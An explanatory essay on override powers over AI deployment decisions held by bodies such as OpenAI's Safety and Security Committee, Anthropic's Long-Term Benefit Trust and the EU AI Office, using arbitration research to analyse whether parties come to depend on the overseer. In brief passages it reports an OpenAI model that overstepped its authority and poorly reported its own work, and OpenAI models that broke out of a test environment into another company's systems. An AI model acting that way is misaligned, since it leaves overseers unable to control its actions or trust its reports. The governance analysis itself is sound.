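# Override powers over AI deployment decisions and how to avoid dependence on the overseer

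## What it means to override an AI deployment decision

An override power over AI deployment is an outside body's standing authority to block, reverse or change a company's decision about an AI model, where the company is entitled to decide first. The company that builds the model is the developer, and the body that may step in is the overseer. A developer makes a deployment decision when it launches a model, widens or narrows access to it, keeps it running or withdraws it. As of late 2026, a few government agencies hold override powers over the largest AI developers, and so does at least one committee inside a developer's own corporate group.

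The case for an override is that a developer under commercial pressure may release something dangerous, and somebody should be able to stop it. The case against is less obvious and comes mostly from fields outside AI, such as public-sector pay arbitration and the international supervision of postwar Bosnia. People who expect a third party to decide the hard questions may stop trying to settle them, and may get worse at it. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on which powers the overseer has.

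### One release decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the agentic model it had launched earlier that month. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of its authority and on reporting its work to the user. It was also less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it kept going when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers.

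OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets out who decides first. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses looser wording, stating that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

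Researchers, the advisory group and outside testers can object to a release. Before the launch of the original Astra, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's hacking abilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But only the leadership and the committee could stop the release. OpenAI presented the September decision as its own, so on the public account there was no override. If the leadership had decided to go ahead, the committee could still have blocked the release. However, neither of the public agreements that describe the committee's powers lets it order the release of a model that the company wants to keep back.

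Not every deployment decision can be undone. OpenAI can reconsider its decision to withhold a model, and can cut off a model that runs on its own servers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can collect the copies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a decision is irreversible, control exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand.

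### Neighbouring arrangements

When an overseer can override a deployment decision, the developer's decision stands unless the overseer acts. Under prior approval, the developer cannot deploy until the approving body agrees, so that body has to review every release and the developer does not really make the final decision. An overseer with override power can leave most releases alone.

Real institutions blur the line between prior approval and an override. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, which sounds like prior approval. The committee's chair has described something closer to an override, where the committee asks for a delay when it is unhappy. The contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company probably determines which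 description fits a routine release, but OpenAI has not published the relevant terms.

When an overseer can only advise, the developer still makes the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on a voluntary basis, as KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* noted, and a developer that dislikes its findings may release anyway. An audit gives evaluators more access, but even those who work on site and have a right to publish cannot halt a release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it unfavourably with bank supervision, where the supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders.

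Liability takes effect later still. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and exposes them to penalties if they break it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy that law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, considers it weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it largely leaves out models that only the company's staff use. However strong the framework is, a penalty only makes a bad release more expensive, and a developer willing to pay can still go ahead.

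### Blocking, reversing, substituting

When an overseer blocks a release, the developer has to come back with something better, so the developer still does most of the thinking.

An overseer reverses a decision already in force by making the developer withdraw the model or restore an earlier limit on access. This is usually more disruptive than a block because customers have already built on the model, and it may come too late to prevent some of the harm. But the overseer has better evidence, because people have seen the model in use.

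Substitution is the strongest form of override. The overseer replaces the developer's decision with its own, setting which customers receive the release, with what safeguards and on what date. The clearest example in the OpenAI agreements concerns resources. The for-profit company must supply its nonprofit parent with the staff, technology and services that the parent reasonably needs. If the two cannot agree on what those are, the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the nonprofit board the final say.

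These categories overlap. An overseer that can require particular safeguards as a condition of release formally has a power to block, but if its requirements are detailed enough, it is more or less making the decision itself.

### Who holds such powers in late 2026

| Body | Source of the power | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | The EU's AI Act | Yes, within the EU: the Commission can have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |
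| US Commerce Department | Export controls, used in 2026 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Yes, as far as export law reaches |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Agreements with two state attorneys general, and the nonprofit board's own resolution | Yes: it can halt a release or demand safeguards |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A special class of shares | No: it chooses directors, and so only influences releases |

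OpenAI's committee got its present standing through a corporate restructuring. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms Delaware obtained for its consent. Under those terms, the committee stays with the nonprofit and may require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. The California memorandum uses nearly the same words. This override is very broad on paper, because the committee can act without waiting for any stated threshold or finding.

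Whether the committee counts as an outside body is debatable. It belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company that ships the models, and its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. But in September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain, which found no public sign that the committee had dedicated staff. Its members are also part-time, so it relies on the company to tell it what is going on. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded July's incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

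Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its questions and requests for data had ended up delaying models on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back. The attorneys general did not acquire a veto over models. California gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to actions such as a change of control, but it gets no notice of releases.

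Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a different kind of institution, although the two are often compared. It has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised on the design, described a body that would gain over time the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic has since announced that Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Under the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, the Trust can elect and remove its directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time.

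The Trust cannot appoint a majority of Anthropic's board alone. It chooses three of the seven directors outright, and other shareholders choose three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but that appointment needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right for release decisions.

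### The negotiations in the background

An override matters well beyond the occasions when somebody uses it, because people bargain with it in mind.

The most direct bargaining is between the developer and the overseer over the conditions of release, such as which tests to run, which safeguards to add, and who gets access first. In an Associated Press interview published by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said his committee can request delays until the company meets certain mitigations. The committee has made two formal requests, compared with "many" informal delays, which suggests that most of its effect comes through this kind of bargaining.

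Developers also negotiate with one another over common standards. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's filing commits the company to hosting evaluators whether or not other developers do, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does. Each company in such talks has to guess what a government would impose if the talks failed, and whether it would prefer that to the proposed deal.

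The last negotiation is between a single company's safety staff and its product staff. They might well negotiate over Jain's trade-off between staying in scope and persisting with a task. At OpenAI, the leadership settles such arguments, and the committee can overrule the leadership. If both groups expect the committee to make the final decision, either may decide that a compromise isn't worth the effort.

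### Dependency

Dependency is a lasting loss of the parties' willingness or ability to decide well without the overseer. Suppose the overseer is active for some years and then leaves or declines to act. The parties have become dependent if their decisions stay worse than they would have been had the overseer never existed. If their decisions are better, they have learned from the overseer.

The loss takes two forms. In the first, parties hold their positions and leave the overseer to settle disputes they could once have resolved themselves. In the second, a developer stops building its own judgement. It runs only the tests the overseer asks for and lets go of the people who would have thought of others.

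Either of these can occur without the other. A developer with excellent evaluators may still refuse to compromise on release conditions because it expects a better outcome from the overseer. Another may settle every dispute within a day by accepting whatever the overseer wants, because it has no view of its own. The second case looks like exemplary cooperation and is probably harder to notice. Kolter's remark that OpenAI never pushed back is consistent with the company agreeing with the committee's reasons, but also with it having stopped forming its own.

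Ordinary compliance is not dependency. If a developer adds a safeguard only because a rule requires it, and drops it when the rule lapses, the developer returns to Q₀, which may be bad but is no worse because of the overseer.

Justified reliance on an expert body is harder to distinguish from dependence. A government agency may know about threats that a developer cannot lawfully learn about, and it would be silly for every developer to duplicate the agency's work. Losing the agency's help would hurt the developer, perhaps for a long time. Reliance is still sensible if it is limited to a specific input and the developer can say what it would do and why, with some chance of noticing when the expert is wrong. OpenAI seems to have relied on agencies in this way when it asked them to examine Astra's hacking abilities while also running its own evaluations.

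Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may reflect vigilant supervision or weak control further upstream, so counting interventions will not show which is happening. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary.

### A proposal for institutional vetoes

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for an override without allowing for dependency at all. Their concern is the military use of AI research. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments produce knowledge of harm but no authority to prevent it. They propose a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication. Predefined conditions, such as credible military integration or surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, would trigger it. A committee would decide collectively, with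 an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation, and people from the affected communities would hold binding votes. Universities could start by rewriting contracts, and funders by attaching conditions to grants.

In the terms used above, this is a blocking power with stated triggers. The precedents offered for it involve different kinds of power. Research ethics boards in medicine give prior approval, while nuclear inspection is closer to an audit ultimately backed by political enforcement.

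The paper also contains a small model, in which the share of harm prevented is

I = D × ρ × r*

Here D is the amount of ethics review, ρ the fraction of responsibility that can be enforced, and r* the restraint that survives competition. Without a veto, responsibility spreads along a chain of n actors, each of whom coordinates with probability α, so ρ = αⁿ⁻¹/n. With the default values (α = 0.95, n = 6), ρ is about 0.13. Each actor chooses its restraint r, given its rivals' average r̄, to maximise β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr². The three terms are, in order, the advantage of being less restrained than others, the prestige of behaving ethically, and the loss from restraint. In the symmetric equilibrium r* = γ/(2κ + β), which is 0.15 at the defaults. Full ethics review (D = 1) then prevents only about 2% of the harm.

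A veto sets ρ to 1 and r* to whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.8, full review prevents 80%. Both values are assumptions, so the model can illustrate the argument but not test it. The model also holds D constant when a veto is introduced. If researchers review their work less carefully because they expect a committee to catch the problems, D falls, and halving it cuts the benefit from 80% to 40%. That is still far better than 2%, so on these numbers dependency does not defeat the case for a veto, but it can remove about half the gain. How far D falls in practice is an empirical question, and Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions.

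## How an expected override changes negotiation

Each side in a dispute over a release compares an offer with what it expects to get if the talks fail and the overseer decides. It has no reason to accept anything worse than this fallback outcome.

Suppose a developer's safety staff and product staff disagree about how far to restrict a new model. Their options range from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (no release), where a middle number might mean access for vetted customers only. The safety staff want a high number and the product staff want a low one. If they cannot agree, an overseer with a power of substitution picks the number for them.

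Suppose everyone knows that the overseer would pick 50, and that asking it to decide has no downside. The safety staff will refuse 49 and the product staff will refuse 51. They could agree on 50, but neither would gain anything over letting the overseer impose it. They have a reason to bargain only if there is a contract zone, a range of agreements that both sides prefer to the overseer's decision, so something has to make that decision unattractive to both of them.

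In an ordinary pay dispute, a strike pushes both sides to compromise because it costs both the union and the employer money. Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, studied disputes in which a neutral arbitrator sets the terms of employment if the two sides can't agree. They argued that the arbitrator's unpredictability plays the same role as the strike, since both sides will give something up to avoid the risk of a bad ruling.

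### The size of the contract zone

Farber and Katz assume that each side's forecast of the ruling follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger σ means the side is less sure what the overseer will do. They also assume constant risk aversion, so a side would give up the same amount to avoid a given gamble wherever on the scale it fell. Here a is the safety staff's risk aversion and b is the product staff's.

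The safety staff's satisfaction with a ruling y is then −e^(−ay), which rises with y but more and more slowly. Its average over the bell curve is −e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2). A guaranteed outcome of μ − aσ²/2 gives the same satisfaction as that average, so the safety staff will accept any agreement above μ − aσ²/2. The product staff, who prefer lower outcomes, will accept any agreement below μ + bσ²/2. If both sides have the same forecast, these limits are (a + b)σ²/2 apart.

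With a = b = 0.02, both sides are mildly cautious: the safety staff would take about 49 for certain in preference to a coin toss between 40 and 60. If both sides expect 50 and σ is 10, they can agree on anything from 49 to 51, a zone of 2 points. If σ is 20, the zone runs from 46 to 54, which is 8 points. Doubling the uncertainty quadruples the room for agreement. (A bell curve doesn't strictly fit on a scale with ends, but even at σ = 20 only about 1% of it falls outside.)

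A referral to the overseer also takes time and preparation, and often delays the launch. Farber and Katz leave such burdens out of their main model but note that they would widen the zone, just as a strike does. If each side would give up 3 points to avoid a referral, the zone grows by 6 points.

Optimism narrows it. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, start from the costs of disagreement and subtract the gap between the two sides' forecasts. Negotiators do tend to be optimistic. In one experiment they cite, participants put the chance that an arbitrator would prefer their offer to their opponent's at 68% on average, although only half of the offers could win. Putting the pieces together:

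width = (a + b)σ²/2 + referral costs − gap between forecasts

The gap is the safety staff's forecast minus the product staff's. In the example, with 3 points of referral costs on each side:

| σ | Gap between forecasts | Points from risk aversion | Points from referral costs | Width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
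| 20 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

A negative width means that no agreement is possible. With σ = 10 and a gap of 9, the safety staff forecast 54.5 and will accept nothing below 50.5, while the product staff forecast 45.5 and will accept nothing above 49.5. Both refusals are reasonable, because each side expects to do better by leaving the decision to the overseer. When σ = 10, agreement is impossible if the gap exceeds 8 points.

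A wide contract zone doesn't guarantee a quick deal. *The relationship between uncertainty, the contract zone, and efficiency* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs who knew each other's limits took, if anything, longer to agree when there was more to divide. Bazerman and Farber calculated that the form of arbitration with more settlements generally had narrower zones, so optimism can't be the only reason talks fail.

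### Where in the zone the sides settle

Farber and Katz suppose that each side captures a fixed share of the zone, depending on its bargaining skill. If the shares are equal, the agreement falls in the middle. If the overseer then becomes stricter, so that both sides expect 60 instead of 50, the whole zone moves up by 10 points, and the agreement moves with it. A committee that has never overruled anybody could therefore still have set the level of restriction on every release. Comparing negotiated decisions with imposed ones would not reveal this influence, because both shift by the same amount.

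The more cautious side gets worse terms. Suppose only the safety staff are risk-averse (a = 0.04, b = 0), with σ = 20 and the same referral costs. The zone is still 14 points wide, but it now runs from 39 to 53, so its midpoint drops from 50 to 46. Kong, Silveira and Tang found this pattern in New Jersey pay disputes, where risk aversion weakened a party's position even though it made that party more likely to win at arbitration.

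Unequal losses from referral have a similar effect. If a referral delays a launch and so loses the product staff 10 points but the safety staff only 1, then at σ = 10 the zone runs from 48 to 61. The product staff will concede a good deal to avoid waiting, so a slow overseer has leverage over a company in a hurry even if its rulings would be mild. This may partly explain how OpenAI's safety committee has influenced releases through informal delays.

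Some people may prefer the gamble. Farber and Katz (1977), in a draft of *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, pointed out that a public employer might blame the arbitrator for unfavourable awards and take the political credit for favourable ones. A product executive who can tell disappointed customers that the overseer forced the restrictions is in a similar position. In the formula, b becomes negative. With a = 0.02, b = −0.03 and σ = 20, uncertainty shrinks the zone by 2 points, instead of widening it by 8 as before. Being able to pass on the blame is probably a large part of an overseer's appeal to executives, and it weakens their incentive to settle.

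### Whether predictability helps

An overseer becomes easier to predict as it decides more cases and explains its reasons. As σ falls, both sides have less fear of a bad ruling, which weakens one of their reasons to settle. But settling also becomes easier because their forecasts converge, since it is hard to be very wrong about a ruling that hardly varies.

Which effect is larger depends on how optimistic the sides are compared with how cautious they are. In the example, cutting σ from 20 to 10 narrows the zone by 6 points, so the zone widens overall only if the forecasts also converge by more than 6 points. Cutting σ from 10 to zero narrows it by only another 2 points, because the effect of uncertainty depends on the square of σ. Making a fairly predictable overseer completely predictable should therefore help unless the two sides' forecasts were already within 2 points of each other. The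 case for an unpredictable overseer is strongest when the two sides are very cautious and have similar forecasts.

Economists disagree about whether to preserve the parties' uncertainty about an arbitrator's ruling. Farber and Katz wanted to preserve it, so they advised against letting arbitrators mediate or otherwise share information with the parties before ruling. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, recommends reducing it because optimism outweighed risk aversion among his laboratory subjects. But an earlier experiment that Babcock and colleagues cite found fewer disputes when the arbitrator was less predictable. Nobody seems to have measured optimism or risk aversion among AI developers.

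Even if predictability does produce more agreements, they may not be worth much. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, recount the economist Vincent Crawford's observation that if an arbitrator is perfectly predictable and arbitration costs the parties anything, they will always settle. They are only agreeing to what the arbitrator would have imposed, to save the fee, but it will look as though the system has taught them to bargain.

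If both sides are certain that the overseer would rule for 50 on the 0–100 scale, and each would give up as much as 3 points to avoid a referral, they have a bargaining zone from 47 to 53. Suppose both groups of staff know of a cheap monitoring tool that makes a release at 40 as safe as one at 50, but the overseer does not. The safety staff can still hold out for at least 47. Farber and Katz warned that a shrinking zone leaves the parties less able to act on facts that only they know. The parties could go years without a referral and still become dependent on the overseer by doing little more than guessing its view.

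### Why the sides stop conceding

So far we have assumed that the ruling doesn't depend on what the two sides say. In practice, a third party hears both positions and may look for a compromise. This causes the chilling effect, in which the parties concede less in negotiation because they expect a third party to decide.

Suppose the overseer forms its own view and then gives half the weight to that view and half to the midpoint of the final offers:

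ruling = ½ × overseer's own view + ½ × (safety staff's offer + product staff's offer)/2

Suppose the overseer's own view is 50, the safety staff ask for 80 and the product staff ask for 20, and the overseer rules halfway between their own view and the midpoint of the two requests. The ruling is then 50. If the safety staff come down to 70, the midpoint falls to 45 and the ruling to 47.5. If the product staff make a matching concession, the ruling returns to 50 and neither side has gained. So a side that expects the case to reach the overseer does better by not conceding, whatever its opponent does.

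Conceding can still be worthwhile if it makes a deal likely enough. Suppose a deal is worth 4 points more to the safety staff than a referral and currently has a 50% chance. Even if the concession left the terms of the deal unchanged, it would have to raise that chance to about 69% to be worth the risk. The less likely a deal looks, the more a concession has to raise its chance, so staff who expect the talks to fail tend to hold back concessions, which makes failure more likely.

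Under the same formula, both sides gain by exaggerating. If the safety staff raise their demand from 80 to 100, the ruling moves 5 points in their favour, and the product staff have the same reason to ask for 0. When both sides make these extreme demands, the overseer learns nothing from their offers, but the offers still move every ruling towards 50, so an overseer that thought 80 was right would impose 65.

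Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, suggests that arbitrators split the difference because compromise makes them look fair to people who might hire them again, and because it is less work than weighing the facts. Compromise can also be sensible if the offers carry information. A part-time safety committee that gets most of its information from the company could easily be drawn to the midpoint for the last two reasons.

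But a fixed weight on the offers can't fully describe how arbitrators decide. Bloom points out that it implies every dispute would go to arbitration with extreme offers. In practice, fewer than a third of disputes usually went to arbitration, and the final offers were typically within a few percentage points of each other. Arbitrators seem to discount unreasonable demands. Bazerman and Farber used estimates based on arbitrators' decisions in hypothetical cases. In these estimates, the facts got about three-quarters of the weight when the offers were close together and over nine-tenths when they were far apart. At those weights, a 10-point concession would shift the award against the party making it by about 1.3 points or less, so the chill would be much milder than in the half-and-half example.

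A ruling near the midpoint of the two sides' offers is not good evidence that the overseer compromised. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argues that the parties place their offers around the ruling they expect. If both groups of staff expect a ruling of about 60, they might ask for 75 and 45. A ruling of 60 would then look like splitting the difference even if the overseer never read the offers.

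The chilling effect, though, depends more on what the parties believe than on how the overseer actually decides. In *Arbitration Forums Revisited*, a practitioner describes parties taking unreasonable positions because they expect the panel to look for a middle ground. Parties may also fear that their offers will be used against them, which Bazerman and Farber consider a plausible cause of failed talks. The safety staff might privately accept 52, but if they offer it and the talks collapse, the product staff can tell the overseer that even the safety staff thought 52 was enough. Civil courts deal with this by refusing to hear evidence of settlement offers. The fear is harder to remove inside a company, where the overseer can probably ask to see the emails.

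### An overseer that favours one side

Suppose everybody knows the overseer favours the product staff, so the expected ruling is 25. With σ = 10, risk aversion of 0.02 and referral costs of 3 points a side, the contract zone runs from 21 to 29. The product staff have little reason to accept anything above 29, because they can get about 25 by refusing to negotiate. The safety staff may believe that 70 is right, but their best option within the system is to settle early for something in the twenties.

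The width of the zone, 8 points, is the same as under a neutral overseer, so a known bias need not lead to more disputes. It changes the terms of the deals, and the lack of disputes can easily be mistaken for a good working relationship. A hidden bias causes more disputes. If only the product staff know about it and the safety staff still expect 50, the gap between forecasts is 25 points and the zone is −17. The two sides will keep going to the overseer until the safety staff discover the bias.

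The safety staff might also refuse to take part. Perhaps they could go to a regulator or the press and expect an outcome of 35, minus 5 points for the harm to themselves. That leaves them with 30, which is more than the 29 they could get at most through negotiation. An overseer that favors one side strongly enough drives the other side out of the process, which then loses that side's knowledge.

Arbitrators can be biased without acting in bad faith. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* (2023) explains that when one party appears repeatedly and the other only once, the arbitrator has an incentive to please the repeat player if it has some say in future appointments. The paper finds that letting each side veto arbitrators, a possible remedy, creates distortions of its own. Equal selection rights don't help much when one side knows more about the candidates.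 Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, found that securities firms used this advantage over their customers to get industry-friendly arbitrators. A developer is the repeat player before its own safety committee, while an outside group objecting to a release may appear only once.

### Where AI releases differ from pay disputes

The model assumes that people learn what to expect. Arbitrators in New Jersey decided 141 police pay cases in 1980, according to Ashenfelter and Bloom's data, and their rulings were still considerably unpredictable. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for a delay twice, by Kolter's account. If rulings vary with σ = 20, the average of two rulings will typically differ from the overseer's true average by about 14 points, and the average of 141 by less than 2. A new AI model may also have abilities that no earlier case involved. Large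 gaps between forecasts could therefore persist for years, especially because each side can interpret the few precedents in its own favour.

The model also assumes that the overseer has no interests of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, a model adept at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would have brought the total to about 120. An administration official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) that the White House objected (*White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). Officials cited security, but some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the additional organisations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not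 a constraint" and that talks about bringing in more parties were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

In this episode, the government used the model and was also fighting Anthropic in two court cases over the military's use of the company's AI tools. Even if the security concern was decisive, a developer facing such an overseer cannot predict the overseer's decision from the safety evidence alone. The developer may do better to offer something the overseer wants, such as reserved computing capacity for government agencies, than to improve its safeguards. The two sides then also bargain over the fallback outcome.

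The most serious problem is that the people a bad release would hurt usually take no part in the negotiation. Farber and Katz model two sides dividing a pie of fixed size, with nobody else affected. In that setting it is reasonable to judge arbitration partly by how seldom the parties need it, since they know their own circumstances best. But suppose that any release below 70 puts outsiders at serious risk, and that the overseer's expected ruling is 50. With σ = 10 and no gap between forecasts, the safety staff and the product staff can agree on anything from 46 to 54, all of which is dangerous. Making it easier for them to settle would not protect outsiders, but raising the expected ruling to 80 would, because the range of possible agreements would then be 76 to 84.

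## Evidence on dependency from police and firefighter pay arbitration

In many American states and Canadian provinces, police officers and firefighters can bargain over pay but are not allowed to strike. If a union and a city cannot agree on a new contract, an arbitrator imposes one, much like an overseer with a power of substitution.

Police and firefighter pay arbitration is the best-measured case of negotiation under a standing outside power. The same union and city negotiate a new contract every two or three years, so researchers can follow a pair over time. Hundreds of other pairs negotiate under the same law, and public agencies often record how each dispute ended. Researchers can also compare workers under arbitration with workers who may strike.

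Researchers have looked for the chilling effect and also for a narcotic effect, in which using a third party once makes bargainers more likely to do so again. In 1963 Willard Wirtz, then US Secretary of Labor, warned that bargainers would come to treat arbitration as an "easy and habit forming release" from hard bargaining (quoted in Bolton and Katok, 1998, *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*).

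The parties reach an impasse when they declare the talks deadlocked and bring in outside help, usually starting with a mediator who can only make suggestions. Many disputes end at that stage, without an arbitrated contract. The arbitrator issues an award, which is a binding contract, only if the earlier steps fail.

### New York's first years

New York's Taylor Law of 1967 banned public-sector strikes and offered mediation and fact-finding instead. A fact-finder hears both sides and recommends terms, which either side may reject. Public employees still went on strike nearly forty times in the next two years. In 1974 the state made arbitration compulsory for police and firefighters, as Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009) recount in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*.

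The argument about dependency started with a 1978 study of these police and firefighter units by Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider. Butler and Ehrenberg (1981) reanalysed its data in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*. Over the first five rounds of bargaining, the share of units that reached an impasse rose from 41% to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65%. Buffalo reached an impasse every time, and the five largest cities in the sample reached one in 90% of their negotiations. Some units never reached an impasse, including 15% of police units and 8% of firefighter units.

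Kochan and Baderschneider then compared units that had already been through an impasse with units that had not. In the second and third rounds, the units with a past impasse were significantly more likely to reach an impasse. By the fourth and fifth rounds, the difference was no longer significant, because units that used to settle had begun to reach impasses too.

Most of these rounds took place before 1974, so the rise was mainly in the use of mediators and fact-finders, who could not impose a settlement. If this was dependency, the parties depended more on help and advice than on an outside decision.

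### Dependency or a quarrelsome city?

Parties that reach an impasse once may do so again simply because they are bad at agreeing. Suppose 50 quarrelsome bargaining units each have an 80% chance of impasse in every round, and 50 calm ones each have a 20% chance, whatever happened in the previous round. In the first round, 40 quarrelsome units and 10 calm ones reach an impasse. Of those 50, 32 quarrelsome units and 2 calm ones reach another in the second round, or 68%. Of the 50 units that settled in the first round, 8 quarrelsome and 8 calm ones reach an impasse in the second, or 32%.

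No unit in the example is changed by its experience, but a researcher who saw only the totals would see the chance of an impasse more than double after a previous one. Abolishing the third party would not make the quarrelsome units less prone to impasses.

Butler and Ehrenberg tried to separate the two explanations by looking at the order of impasses and settlements. If a unit's chance of impasse never changes, two impasses and one settlement are equally likely to come in any order. Under a narcotic effect, the impasses should bunch at the end, because the first one makes later ones more likely. They found this pattern in the first three rounds and the opposite in the last three. They suggested that the novelty had worn off or that the awards had disappointed people.

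Kochan and Baderschneider replied by repeating the test on a fuller set of units. For the last three rounds, the units with exactly two impasses divided as follows:

| Order of outcomes | Butler and Ehrenberg's sample | Fuller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, impasse, impasse | 7 | 10 |
| Impasse, settlement, impasse | 11 | 19 |
| Impasse, impasse, settlement | 23 | 11 |

The apparent reversal is not a strong finding, because it disappears in the fuller sample. Butler and Ehrenberg had left out, among others, units with three-year contracts and units that had not settled by mid-1976. They also dropped five cases because of an error in the codebook that Kochan and Baderschneider had given them.

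The evidence for an early narcotic effect also has a weakness, because impasses were becoming more common across the state. If every unit's chance of impasse rises over time, perhaps because city finances are getting worse, impasses will cluster at the end of the period even if nobody has become dependent.

Butler and Ehrenberg also ran regressions that gave each city its own baseline, to test whether a recent impasse raised the chance of another above that baseline. They found that it lowered the chance. Kochan and Baderschneider objected that this method yields no information about a city like Buffalo, whose outcome never varies, although such cities worry policymakers the most. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that Buffalo was dependent. A city that reaches an impasse every time has the same record whether the first impasse made it dependent or it was unable to settle from the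 start.

Using a separate baseline for each city also distorts the estimate when there are few rounds. Suppose a city negotiates twice and its outcome changes, so it has one impasse and one settlement. Compared with the city's own average, impasses are above it in one round and below it in the other, so an impasse seems to prevent another even if the two rounds are independent. The distortion shrinks with more rounds, but these regressions had only four. Butler and Ehrenberg's other technique, which used changes between rounds, avoids the problem in principle and also gave a negative result.

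In *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, Chelius and Extejt (1985) refined the test and added data from Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania. They concluded that the narcotic effect disappears after the first years of bargaining under a new law.

### Thirty years later

If arbitration were steadily addictive, New York's police and firefighters should have been using it more and more. Kochan and colleagues went back to check:

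| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter contracts that an arbitrator imposed | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts that an arbitrator imposed | 31% | 9% |

The later percentages are approximate because nobody had recorded how many contracts came up for negotiation each year. Kochan and colleagues estimated the number from the 423 bargaining units and the average contract length. Even if they overestimated it by a quarter, the impasse rate for police would be 50%, still far below 74%. The lack of systematic state impasse records between 1976 and 1995 is a more serious problem, because nobody can tell when the rate fell or what else changed at the time.

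Kochan and colleagues suggest that the availability of arbitration may have made the parties more realistic. They also report that the process had become much slower, which gives both sides another reason to settle. The parties may have been settling for what they expected an arbitrator to impose, so a fall in awards does not show that they were deciding independently. Between 2001 and 2006, negotiated and arbitrated police raises were nearly identical, at 3.3% to 3.6%. However, arbitrators also base their awards on settlements elsewhere, so the influence runs both ways.

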